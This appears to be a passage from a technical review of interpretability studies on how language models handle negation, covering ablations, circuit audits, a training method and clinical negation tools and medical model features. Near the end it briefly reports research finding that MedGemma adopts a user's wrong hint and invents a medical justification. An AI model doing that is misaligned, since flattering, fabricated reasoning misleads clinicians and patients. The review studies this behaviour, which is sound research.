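Zhou and colleagues studied six base models, which are trained only to predict text and not tuned to follow instructions. Each had about 7 billion parameters. The word "not" nearly always shifted the models' logits in the right direction, but the wrong answer often still scored higher. A typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

The team devised an ablation called attention sinking to find what was outweighing the negation. Heads that have no role on a given prompt tend to attend to the first token, a start marker that carries no meaning. A sunk head can attend only to that token and the current one. On the pneumonia prompt, a head sunk at the final "is" could no longer use information from "no" or "pneumonia", but it would still process "is". This should disturb the model less than zeroing the head, because at the last position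 the six models already give 64% to 80% of their attention to the first and current tokens.

The team sank every head from a chosen layer to the end of the model and tried different starting layers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model preferred the right answer, with the best starting layer in the last column.

| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Negated, late attention sunk | Sinking starts at |
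|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | Layer 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | Layer 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | Layer 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | Layer 27 of 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | Layer 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | Layer 21 of 32 |

Sinking removed between 18% and 38% of the errors on negated prompts and left accuracy on plain prompts almost unchanged. General damage to the models would have pulled accuracy towards 50%, so some of the attention in late layers must have been promoting wrong answers. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the best layer using the same prompts on which it reports results. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

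Zhou and colleagues argue that the models' near-50% accuracy was not due to guessing, based on saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off, which suggests that the model first learned to favour the un-negated answer and later only partly unlearned this preference. The choice of answer words explains little of the low accuracy on negated prompts, which rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points when the team averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt.

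The heads that undermine negation are called "shortcut attention heads", but the experiments sank whole layers, so nobody knows which heads are responsible. Layers may also be too coarse a unit, because in Llama 3.1 8B the attention that handles negation and the attention that undermines it are only about three layers apart. Sinking a few layers around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, sinking a few around layer 17 raised it, and sinking much later ones made no difference.

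### Evidence for a constructed "not Y"

Zhou and colleagues then traced the negation itself through Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

First, attention carries information about "not" to the negated phrase. The team recorded the residual stream at the end of "amphibian" in both versions of each prompt and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart. By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right on prompts it wasn't trained on. The word at that position is the same in both versions, so the difference must have arrived through attention. However, the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information.

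Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. In one intervention, the researchers inserted attention outputs from the last position of the plain prompt into the negated run, a few layers at a time, and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. In another, they disabled attention in the same groups of layers. Both interventions pointed to the layers around layer 14 in Llama and to middle layers in Mistral.

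To find out what these layers write, the team used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one and multiplies it by the final matrix to list the words it promotes or demotes. The attention outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the ten most promoted words at each of layers 10 to 18. On more than 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. The most demoted words included one related to Y itself on more than 30% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both construction and suppression, but mainly construction.

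The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. With ten words from each of nine layers, every prompt had 90 chances to produce a match and needed only one. The checker's instructions were also fairly lenient, with a worked example that counts the word "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues report no match rate for the plain prompts, so it is unclear how many matches would occur without negation. Their better evidence is that matches were most common at layer 14, which they had already identified through interventions.

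Finally, MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the result into an answer. To find the SAE features responsible for this step, the team inspected about 50 features by hand on each of 20 prompts. They found 13 interpretable features across 8 of the prompts. One promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. On the other prompts, either the team could not interpret the features or the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the whole effect.

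### A shared signal in Gemma 3

Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their benchmark has 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions. They counted a negated question only if the model had answered the plain version correctly, which the models did between 32% and 54% of the time.

Larger Gemma 3 models changed their answers more often, with rates of 39% for the 4B version, 47% for 12B and 63% for 27B. Rates also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 74% of cases on a set of questions about images but in only 35% on a set of reasoning problems. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 61% and 32%. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

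Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. People, by contrast, are thought to use what they know about the right answer to rule it out. Models also favoured particular answers to negated questions. When the favoured answer was also the original one, models were less likely to change it in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

The team then studied four open models, mainly the 12B version of Gemma 3, using pairs on which the model had successfully changed its answer. They measured how far each intervention moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities back towards its value on the plain question, where 0% means no change and 100% means a full return.

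In Gemma 3 12B, information about negation reaches the final position indirectly, through other words in the question. Replacing the information passed from "not" to "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 produced a 15% shift. In layers 22 to 25, replacing the information passed to the final position from "the capital of" and from the question's other words produced shifts of 22% each. Replacing the information passed directly from "not" to the final position produced a shift of only 1.3%.

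By layer 22, negation had changed the residual stream at the final position in much the same direction for every question. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal. Subtracting this signal at the most effective layer restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

The signal looked much weaker in the other model families. At layer 24, removing it gave a shift of 25% in Gemma 3 12B, but −1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% in Qwen3.5 9B. The choice of layer seems to explain the weak result in Llama. The most effective layer there was 13, and in a later experiment on factual questions, removing the signal at layer 14 gave a shift of 21%. Zhou and colleagues had used different prompts and a different method, and also found this part of Llama important. In Qwen, the shift was still only 5% at layer 16.

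### Weaker recall and stock alternatives

To see what the signal changes, Yoon and colleagues ranked the later attention heads by how much negation altered their attention, and the later MLP neurons by an estimate of how much each favoured the new answer. They then reset the top five heads and top 256 neurons in Gemma 3 12B to the values they had on the plain question. The table shows the resulting change in each answer's natural log-probability, where a change of 1 multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

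| Intervention on the negated question | Original answer | New answer | Shift towards plain question | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset what one head reads from "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% | – |
| Reset five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| Reset 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Reset both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% | 2.2% |
| Double negation's effect on the 256 neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% | – |

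These components clearly matter. The team describes three roles for them, and the evidence for the roles is more mixed.

The first role is to weaken recall. Some heads attend less to the subject of a negated question, here "Spain", and so retrieve less support for "Madrid". In successful cases, head 13 in layer 31 cut its attention to the subject from 36% to 9%, but undoing that change in this one head shifted the answer by less than 1%. Replacing everything the final position read from the subject in layers 28 to 31 shifted it by 16%, so the weakened recall must be spread over many heads.

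Other heads are supposed to support every answer of the right kind, such as all cities. Head 8 in layer 25 is one of the main examples, but removing its output raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.47 and lowered that of the new answer by 0.49. A head that supported all cities equally would have lowered both, so this one also seems to suppress the original answer.

According to the team, the neurons promote particular alternatives. Within each kind of answer, they tended to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, which fits the finding that models produce some alternatives more readily than others. But doubling negation's effect on the neurons also cut the new answer's probability to roughly a third. The new answer became more likely relative to the original only because the original's probability fell much more, so the neurons also do a good deal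 of suppressing.

Yoon and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to learn two sets of directions in the residual stream, one for the kind of answer and one for the choice of answer within that kind. Negation changed activations along the second set but left those along the first largely unchanged. Within each kind, the change was towards the answer the model usually ranks highest, even when the original answers differed. This is good evidence that the model doesn't identify the answer to exclude and then choose among the rest.

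### Training models to change their answers

Yoon and colleagues used these findings to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits and enlarges it:

$$\tilde\ell = \ell_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}} - \ell_{\text{plain}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

$\ell_{\text{plain}}$ and $\ell_{\text{negated}}$ are the logits for the first token of the answer. The method uses the smallest $\beta$ that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by at least the margin the original answer had on the plain question, so confident answers need a larger correction.

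Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 10 and 6 on the plain question and 8 and 7 on the negated one, so the model answers "Madrid" to both. Multiplying the change between the questions by $\beta$ gives enlarged logits of $10 - 2\beta$ and $6 + \beta$. When $\beta$ is about 2.7, "Paris" leads by 4, as "Madrid" did on the plain question. Training pushes the model's predictions on the negated question towards the enlarged logits, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on plain questions close to the original model's.

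The team trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, one of the six question sets, and tested it on all six. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give a specified alternative, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards the model for preferring an alternative to the original. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that are of the right kind. "Variety" is 100% minus the share taken by the most common answer. All figures are percentages.

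| Method | PopQA: changed | Right kind | Variety | Other five sets: changed | Right kind | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| SFT | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
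| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

Each of the standard methods has a side effect. SFT taught the model to repeat the same few answers, while unlikelihood training and DPO often produced answers of the wrong kind. ALiT mostly avoided both problems and generalized to question types not used in training.

One set of results from Yoon and colleagues seems inconsistent. They also split the questions by whether the original answer was the model's top answer under negation. With ALiT, the model changed its answer 40% of the time when it was and 67% of the time when it was not. An overall rate should lie between the rates of its two parts, but the overall rates are 97% and 85%. A different way of averaging might explain this, but the team doesn't mention one. If the split figures are right, the model's top answers under negation remain a serious problem after training.

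It is also hard to say how much circuit analysis contributed to the repair. ALiT uses only the model's output logits and adjusts weights throughout the attention and MLP layers, without targeting the five heads or 256 neurons. Ordinary testing revealed the link between confidence and repetition. The internal analysis did show that the model's own response to "not" was worth amplifying, though the sensitivity scores of Zhou and colleagues suggest the same idea.

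*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, reports very similar findings for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In these models too, negation first combines with the relation (such as "the capital of"), then reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers, where it reduces attention to the subject. The paper could be an earlier version of the work by Yoon and colleagues, but they do not cite it and nothing else confirms the connection. Until this is clear, it is safer not to count the two papers as independent evidence.

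### An audit of the GPT-2 negation circuit

Al Mofael and colleagues make the boldest claim about a negation circuit, but their own numbers don't support it. They describe a small group of attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small as "a minimal yet functionally critical subcircuit" for negation.

They built 12,000 pairs of sentences from eight templates. Their score, described earlier, is the target word's log-probability after the plain sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and a positive score counts as a failure. On that definition, GPT-2 small failed on more than half of the pairs in seven of the eight templates:

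| Template | Average score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 2.04 | 100% |
| Likes | 3.76 | 100% |
| Colour | 0.99 | 86% |
| Job | 1.30 | 84% |
| Ability | 0.96 | 60% |
| In a container | 1.88 | 55% |
| Has an object | 0.08 | 51% |
| Drives a vehicle | −2.26 | 25% |

If the score identifies failures correctly, the model mostly lacks the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain. But the score may be wrong about which cases are failures, and then the experiments measured something other than that behaviour.

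The researchers searched for heads using the ability template, which contrasts phrases such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They took each head's output from the plain sentence and inserted it into the negated one, at the last position only, then ranked the heads by how much the score rose across 938 pairs. Head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4 came near the top. They then tested the chosen heads on 402 other pairs.

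Al Mofael and colleagues set the heads to zero in the negated run, and the score rose. Their next step was a "rescue", which should undo the damage by restoring the heads' original values. They inserted the values from the plain sentence instead, and the score rose further. They acknowledge that this was not a recovery and interpret it as showing that the heads are sufficient to push the model towards the plain reading.

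A rising score instead means that the target became even less likely in the negated run. Suppose the target has a log-probability of −2 after the plain sentence and −3 after the negated one, which gives a score of 1. If inserting the plain values made the negated run behave like the plain one, the target's log-probability would rise to −2 and the score would fall to 0. Since the average score on this template was already positive, inserting the plain values on average moved the negated run further from the plain one.

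The outside test used xNot360, a set of 360 sentence pairs. Zeroing eight of the heads moved the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of less than 1%, and the rescue moved it to 0.764. The researchers define a lower score as better, so the model became very slightly better at negation without the circuit. Al Mofael and colleagues interpret this to mean that the circuit carries over to natural text with its direction reversed. A simpler reading is that the heads make almost no difference on this text.

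Zeroing the chosen heads changed the probability of the target word after negated ability sentences, while zeroing random heads did not. The effect had the same direction for "can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never". This is a modest result, showing that these heads affect predictions on this template. The researchers never ran the model with only these heads active or tested whether the group could be smaller, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it "minimal" or a "circuit".

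### Negation with nonsense words

*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that GPT-2 small is a good place to look for a negation circuit. The model did little better than chance on artificial logic tasks, and the paper concluded that the model relied on which words were present rather than on how they fitted together.

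A study of Gemma 2 27B replaced the content words with invented ones. This is a useful control because a model trained on many statements that birds fly may complete a sentence about birds from memorized facts, but it has no such facts about an invented word. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a small set of features at layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Changing these features could reverse the model's logical conclusion, so they seem to represent negation in general rather than a particular word. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit cues and left forms such as "unhappy" for later work.

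Tariq and colleagues also traced a path forward from the early layers. Ablating features there weakened later representations by about 40%, which is evidence that the early and late features are connected. It doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the path would produce by itself.

### Construction or suppression?

Zhou and Yoon disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found that information about "not" first reaches a nearby phrase and then moves to the final position through the middle layers. Both found some promotion of new answers and some suppression of old ones. They differ on which matters more, but their different prompts and methods could explain much of that difference.

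Zhou and colleagues' prompts name the thing to exclude. "Not an amphibian" describes a class of animals, and a model could plausibly represent that class and list its members. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so the model has to recall the answer before it can exclude it. Weaker recall is therefore a natural way to avoid saying "Madrid". Cities that are not the capital of Spain also don't form a useful class, beyond cities in general, which may be why the models default to certain cities.

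The teams also looked for suppression in different ways. Zhou and colleagues looked for words that an attention output pushes down. This method would miss a head that stops reading from "Spain", because such a head pushes nothing down. Yoon and colleagues compared the same head on two versions of the question, which reveals a loss of support. But they began choosing neurons by estimating how much each one favoured the new answer over the old, so they were bound to find neurons that helped the new answer, hurt the old one or did both.

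Zhou and colleagues may have missed a further difference because they held the attention patterns in all other layers fixed when they patched one group of layers. Their experiment therefore could not show middle layers changing where later heads attend. According to Yoon and colleagues, this change is how recall weakens.

Differences between the models seem less likely to be the main explanation, since both teams included Llama 3.1 8B and found the same region important. But Zhou and colleagues used the base version and Yoon and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one, and most of the detailed results on weaker recall come from Gemma 3. The obvious experiment is to give one model both kinds of question and apply both methods to each, but nobody has reported doing this.

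Construction seems the better guess for the pneumonia prompts, because these prompts name the disease and offer a fixed pair of opposites. A search should still allow for heads that contribute by attending less.

### Why models get negation wrong

The two explanations of failure concern different parts of the score, which was split earlier into a bias $b$ and a cue effect $c$. Zhou and colleagues attribute failure to the bias, which late attention strengthens, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a cue effect too weak to overcome a confident answer. Both explanations can be right, and improving either the bias or the cue effect would help.

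Yoon and colleagues tested their explanation on 606 questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer. The model still responded to "not" in these cases, but more weakly than when it succeeded. For example, the head in layer 31 cut its attention to the subject from 38% to 17%, compared with 36% to 9% in successes. Doubling negation's effect on the 256 neurons changed the answer in 41% of these failures. Stopping five heads from reading the subject changed it in only 5%, and combining the two interventions changed just one percentage point more than the neuron intervention alone. Further weakening recall through these heads therefore does little to correct the model.

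The team also checked whether these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes, and found no sign of this in any of the four models. The part of the recall mechanism that the researchers identified therefore doesn't explain why confident answers are hard to overturn.

Instructions such as "do not say Paris" may not share a mechanism with statements of the form "X is not Y". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) split the contribution to the forbidden word's logit by layer and found that when the model failed, late MLP blocks promoted the word more and late attention suppressed it less than when the model obeyed. In this setting, late attention helps the model obey. The instruction lowered the word's probability too little in 40% of the failures, and mentioning the word made it more likely in just over a quarter. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025)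 also studied models that mention what an instruction forbids, but leaves identifying the circuits to future work.

### What nobody has traced yet

Scope is the largest gap. The studies by Zhou, Yoon and Al Mofael use short prompts with one thing to negate, so they can't show how a model decides which of two findings a "no" applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave models worked examples of two tasks, finding the negation cue in a sentence and finding its scope. They tried to extract a "function vector" for each task, a single vector that makes the model perform it. This worked for cues but was harder for scope, perhaps because models have no compact representation of the scope task or because the method is too simple to capture one.

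Other languages may need different circuits. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that in Chinese, the negating word can merge with the word it negates into a single token. No head would then have to move the negation from one word to the other, which is the first step that Zhou and colleagues found in English. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* steers multilingual models by adding negation directions to the residual stream, so it concerns what the models represent rather than which components process negation.

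### How close the studies come to a minimal circuit

None of the three most detailed studies reports a faithfulness score.

| Study | What the researchers located | Closest thing to a circuit test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Groups of attention layers, and 13 interpretable features | Replacing or sinking a few attention layers at a time |
| Yoon and colleagues | Five heads and 256 neurons, after the negation signal | Resetting them in the intact model, which undoes 35% of negation's effect |
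| Al Mofael and colleagues | Up to a few heads in layers 4 to 6 | Zeroing the heads, with a rescue that restores nothing |

Yoon and colleagues come closest to finding the full circuit for negation, but resetting the heads and neurons they identified undoes only 35% of negation's effect, rather than the 100% expected of a full circuit. They searched only the final position and the layers after the signal, which excluded the earlier steps.

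They have a better test for that later part of the model. On factual questions, they removed the negation signal from Gemma 3 12B, which shifted the answers 32% of the way back to those for the plain question. They then gave the selected heads and neurons the values they normally have under negation. This cut the shift to 9%, so these components carried about 70% of the signal's effect. The same calculation gives about 60% for Gemma 3 4B and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are not faithfulness scores, because everything else in the model kept running, but they suggest that a fairly small set of components carries much of the signal's effect in the later part of the model.

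It is uncertain how compact the circuit is, because its components partly depend on the question. Yoon and colleagues also ranked the neurons separately for 72 types of question, and on average only 22% of the top 256 neurons for one type were also in the overall top 256. The circuit for questions about capitals may therefore differ from the one for questions about colours. They also write that their tracing experiments do not identify a unique sequence of steps.

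Studies of behaviours like this can meet a stricter standard. *Failure by Interference* accepted a circuit for closing brackets only if it reached an average faithfulness of 0.9 on test prompts. In its early experiments, fast approximations such as edge attribution patching failed to produce reasonable circuits. A negation study could start with the components that Yoon and colleagues found, add the early layers that carry information about "not" to the words around it, and apply the same threshold. It should also include the late attention that favours the wrong answer.

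## Negation in clinical text and the first internal studies of medical models

Each prompt in those studies contains one thing to negate, but in a clinical note a doctor may rule out seven symptoms with a single "no", record a suspicion without confirming it, and mention the patient's mother in the next line. Hospitals had software to handle this long before language models, so a circuit for clinical negation is only useful if it adds something to what that software does.

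### Absent, possible or historical

Developers of clinical software use the term *assertion detection* for classifying each finding in a text as present in the patient, absent, possible, in the past, or about somebody else.

| Text | Status | Why it is awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Patient denies chest pain. | Absent | The cue is a verb |
| No acute fracture. | Absent | The patient may still have an old fracture |
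| Cannot exclude pneumonia. | Possible | Two negative expressions, but no negated finding |
| Stroke in 2015. | Historical | True of the patient, but not a new event |
| Mother had a heart attack at 52. | Someone else | The finding is real, but the patient doesn't have it |
| Return if fever develops. | Hypothetical | Nothing has happened yet |
| No fever, chills, cough, chest pain, nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. | All absent | One cue covers seven findings |

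Real reports are less tidy than these examples. *PromptRad* (2026), a paper on labelling radiology reports, quotes one that mentions a liver cyst and continues "No obvious hypervascular nodule nor HCC in both lobes liver". The "No" applies to both the nodule and HCC, a liver cancer, but not to the cyst in the previous sentence. Another report contains "R/O metastasis". R/O stands for "rule out", which is usually a request to check for a disease, whereas "ruled out" means that someone has checked and not found it. *PromptRad* counts R/O as a negation that misleads NegBio, an older rule-based program, but "possible" seems a better label for the metastasis than "absent".

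Negation cues in chest X-ray reports also include "resolved" and "removed", which *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) lists alongside "no" and "not". A resolved pneumonia is absent now but is part of the patient's history, so a program that allows only one label per finding loses one of these facts.

How often each status occurs depends on the documents. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests question answering on MIMIC-IV, a large research collection of anonymised hospital records. Of roughly 3,900 findings, it labels 11.2% as absent, 2.4% as possible and 1.8% as historical. A program that treated every finding as a current problem would misclassify about one in six. In the test set of i2b2 2010, a standard dataset for assertion detection, 20.6% of the 12,592 findings are absent and 5.2% are possible. i2b2 has no label for historical findings, so a program trained on it does not learn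 to distinguish an old stroke from a new one.

### NegEx and ConText

Wendy Chapman and colleagues published NegEx, the best-known rule-based method, in 2001. As Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, describe it, NegEx uses text-matching patterns to find negation cues and their scope within a sentence. On "No effusion, but there is pneumonia", a program of this type works as follows:

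1. It receives the sentence with the findings, "effusion" and "pneumonia", already marked.
2. It searches the sentence for cues from a fixed list, such as "no", "denies" and "without", and finds "No".
3. It checks a list of exceptions. "No change in the pneumonia" contains "no" but means that the pneumonia is still there, so "no change" doesn't count as a cue.
4. It works out the scope. A cue covers findings within a certain distance, and a word such as "but" ends the scope early. "Effusion" falls inside the scope and "pneumonia" falls outside.
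5. It labels the effusion as absent and leaves the pneumonia as present.

In 2007, Chapman and others applied the same idea in ConText to identify who has a condition and when they had it. "Mother" before "heart attack" assigns the finding to a relative, and "history of" marks it as past. Without such a cue, ConText treats the finding as the patient's current problem.

Any fixed window will miss the negation in some lists. Kocaman and colleagues found that 95% of the relevant context words in i2b2 lay between 9 tokens before the finding and 15 tokens after it, and they built this window into one of their neural networks. In the list of seven symptoms above, "No" comes 14 tokens before "diarrhoea" if commas count as tokens. A window that starts nine tokens before "diarrhoea" would exclude "No", so the diarrhoea would look like a present symptom.

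The great advantage of rules is that an engineer can find the one responsible for a mistake, read it and change it. Circuit analysis is an attempt to get similar access to models that learned negation without hand-written rules.

### How often current tools are wrong

Kocaman and colleagues compared several systems on the i2b2 test set. The table appears to give F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the system's "absent" labels that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of absent findings that it catches):

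$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| System | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| NegEx | 0.897 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.805 |
| Amazon's medical text service | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.737 |
| Microsoft's text service | 0.761 | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.800 |

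The comparison that puts NegEx, a set of rules from 2001, slightly ahead of GPT-4o is unfair to GPT-4o. NegEx matched only 1,978 of the 2,594 absent findings (76%), and its F1 score of 0.897 must leave out the other 616. If they counted as misses, its F1 score could not exceed 0.87 even with perfect precision.

There are other reasons for caution. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells the fine-tuned models. They trained those models on other text from the same dataset, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. They also had to disguise the text they sent to GPT-4o, including the medical terms, because i2b2 forbids sharing the data with cloud services. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026.

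The gap between categories is more informative than the gap between systems. No system reached 0.8 on "possible", though the best ones exceeded 0.97 on "absent". The classifier in *ClinicalBench*, which uses 31 cue phrases for absence and 32 for uncertainty, has the same weakness. When physicians checked a sample of its labels from 43 patients, it scored 0.970 on absent findings and 0.667 on possible ones. Half of its "possible" labels were wrong, usually because a word like "likely" appeared near a finding that the physicians considered present.

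The sample contained only 51 absent findings, of which the classifier missed two. The true miss rate could be from about 0.5% to 13%, so the score of 0.970 may overstate the classifier's performance. Still, the labels seem useful. On questions that depend on negation, uncertainty, conditions or family history, a system with the labels scored on average 16.1 percentage points higher than one without.

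The simpler tools are also faster. For 100 findings, the fine-tuned Llama took 294 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, a small neural network took 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, and NegEx took 1 second.

If the prompts in a circuit study offer only "absent" and "present", they test the distinction that existing tools already handle well. The resulting circuit would not explain how a model recognises "possible", where the tools make many more mistakes.

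### Matching negated text to images

Some medical models work with images as well as text. CLIP, the best-known design, has one encoder for images and one for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. A doctor can then type a description and retrieve the X-rays whose vectors are closest. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" share most of their words, and CLIP models tend to give them similar vectors.

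Ko and Park explain why an obvious remedy, training the model with negated captions as wrong answers, can backfire. "No pneumothorax" is a wrong caption for an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax (air around the lung), but it is correct for every X-ray in the training batch without one. Ordinary training would treat those matches as wrong too. Ko and Park avoid this by giving partial credit to captions that also fit, instead of marking each pair right or wrong.

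In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) tested how well a medical vision-language model handles negation, using 70 chest X-rays, half of them with an effusion. They wrote 99 prompts and checked the ten images the model retrieved for each. The untuned model often returned X-rays with an effusion when the prompt said there was none. Training the text encoder on 230 images with ordinary captions improved accuracy on negated prompts by about 10%. A second round, which paired each image and caption with their opposites, brought the gain to nearly 15%. Accuracy on positive prompts fell slightly both times.

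The study covers one condition and a small test set, and it is not entirely clear which model it tested. Vu and Sheshappanavar call it CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, but the name of the checkpoint they list refers to LAION-2B, a general collection of web images. The model may therefore have had less medical training than the name CheXagent suggests.

### Medical features

None of the work so far explains how a model arrives at its answer. Researchers have begun to look inside medical models, but mostly for diseases, drugs and reasoning steps, and much of their evidence is correlational.

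Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, fed drug names to Gemma 2 9B and recorded which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features became active. A simple classifier used those features to predict whether each drug causes four kinds of harm, such as acute kidney injury. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.902 and 0.963. This shows that the features contain information about these harms, but the researchers changed nothing inside the model, so they can't tell whether it uses those features when someone asks about a drug. One feature in the kidney classifier seems to respond to footwear and ankles, and only about 47% of the selected features were related to science.

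The training text partly determines which features an SAE can find. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), SAEs trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than general ones, and their features included recognisable concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. But about 183,000 of the 195,000 training examples were questions from medical entrance exams. Exam questions are usually written in full sentences, unlike clinical shorthand such as "Denies CP, SOB", so these SAEs may be poorly suited to finding negation features in clinical notes.

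Modi, Krull and colleagues used hospital notes in *Understanding Clinical Reasoning Variability in Medical Large Language Models* (January 2026). They altered physician-checked cancer cases in 355 ways and gave them to GPT-5, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 70B. Changing only the prompt format shifted cancer-staging accuracy by more than 50%, and models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case contained too little information for one.

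The team also trained SAEs on a billion tokens of MIMIC-IV notes. In MedGemma, the most active features represented which word was present, and weaker ones represented its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information more evenly. These results don't link the unstable answers to a circuit. If negation follows the same pattern in MedGemma, the strongest features at "pneumonia" would be much the same after "no" as after "clear", and anyone who inspected only the top few would miss the difference.

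In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) use transcoders, which model what an MLP block computes, to study diagnosis. Their results suggest that language models reach a diagnosis in two parallel ways, by matching patterns and by reasoning through intermediate steps. Pattern matching could be risky with negated symptoms if "denies chest pain" still counts towards a pattern that includes chest pain.

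Other behaviours may have no small circuit. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tried to isolate the circuits by which MedGemma 27B adopts a user's wrong hint and invents a medical justification for it. They found instead that this bias was highly distributed and took several forms.

### Changing the answer by changing a feature

Steering gives stronger evidence than correlation because the researcher changes a feature and observes the effect on the output. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, steered features linked to reasoning and got more correct answers on every benchmark they tried. But the models also reasoned at greater length, which may be enough to explain the gain.

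Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues tested steering more carefully in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (October 2026). They cite the study of reasoning variability by Modi and colleagues as one of few earlier attempts to study the internals of clinical models. They used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Professional coders had already given each summary a diagnosis code, and the team used these codes to sort the summaries into 17 groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease.

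For each group $C$, they averaged the SAE feature activations over the summaries inside the group and over those outside it. The difference, translated back into the model's own activations, gives a direction that they call a concept centre:

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,\big(\bar z_{C} - \bar z_{\text{not } C}\big)$$

A single feature was often enough to recognise a group. The best single features had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

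The team then asked each model to pick the right disease group from a lettered list and added the matching direction to the residual stream at the last token. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the probability of the right letter by 0.069, from 0.376. Adding random directions of the same size raised it by about 0.025, which leaves about 0.044 attributable to the concept. The team also used directions for the wrong disease group and directions built from shuffled labels as controls.

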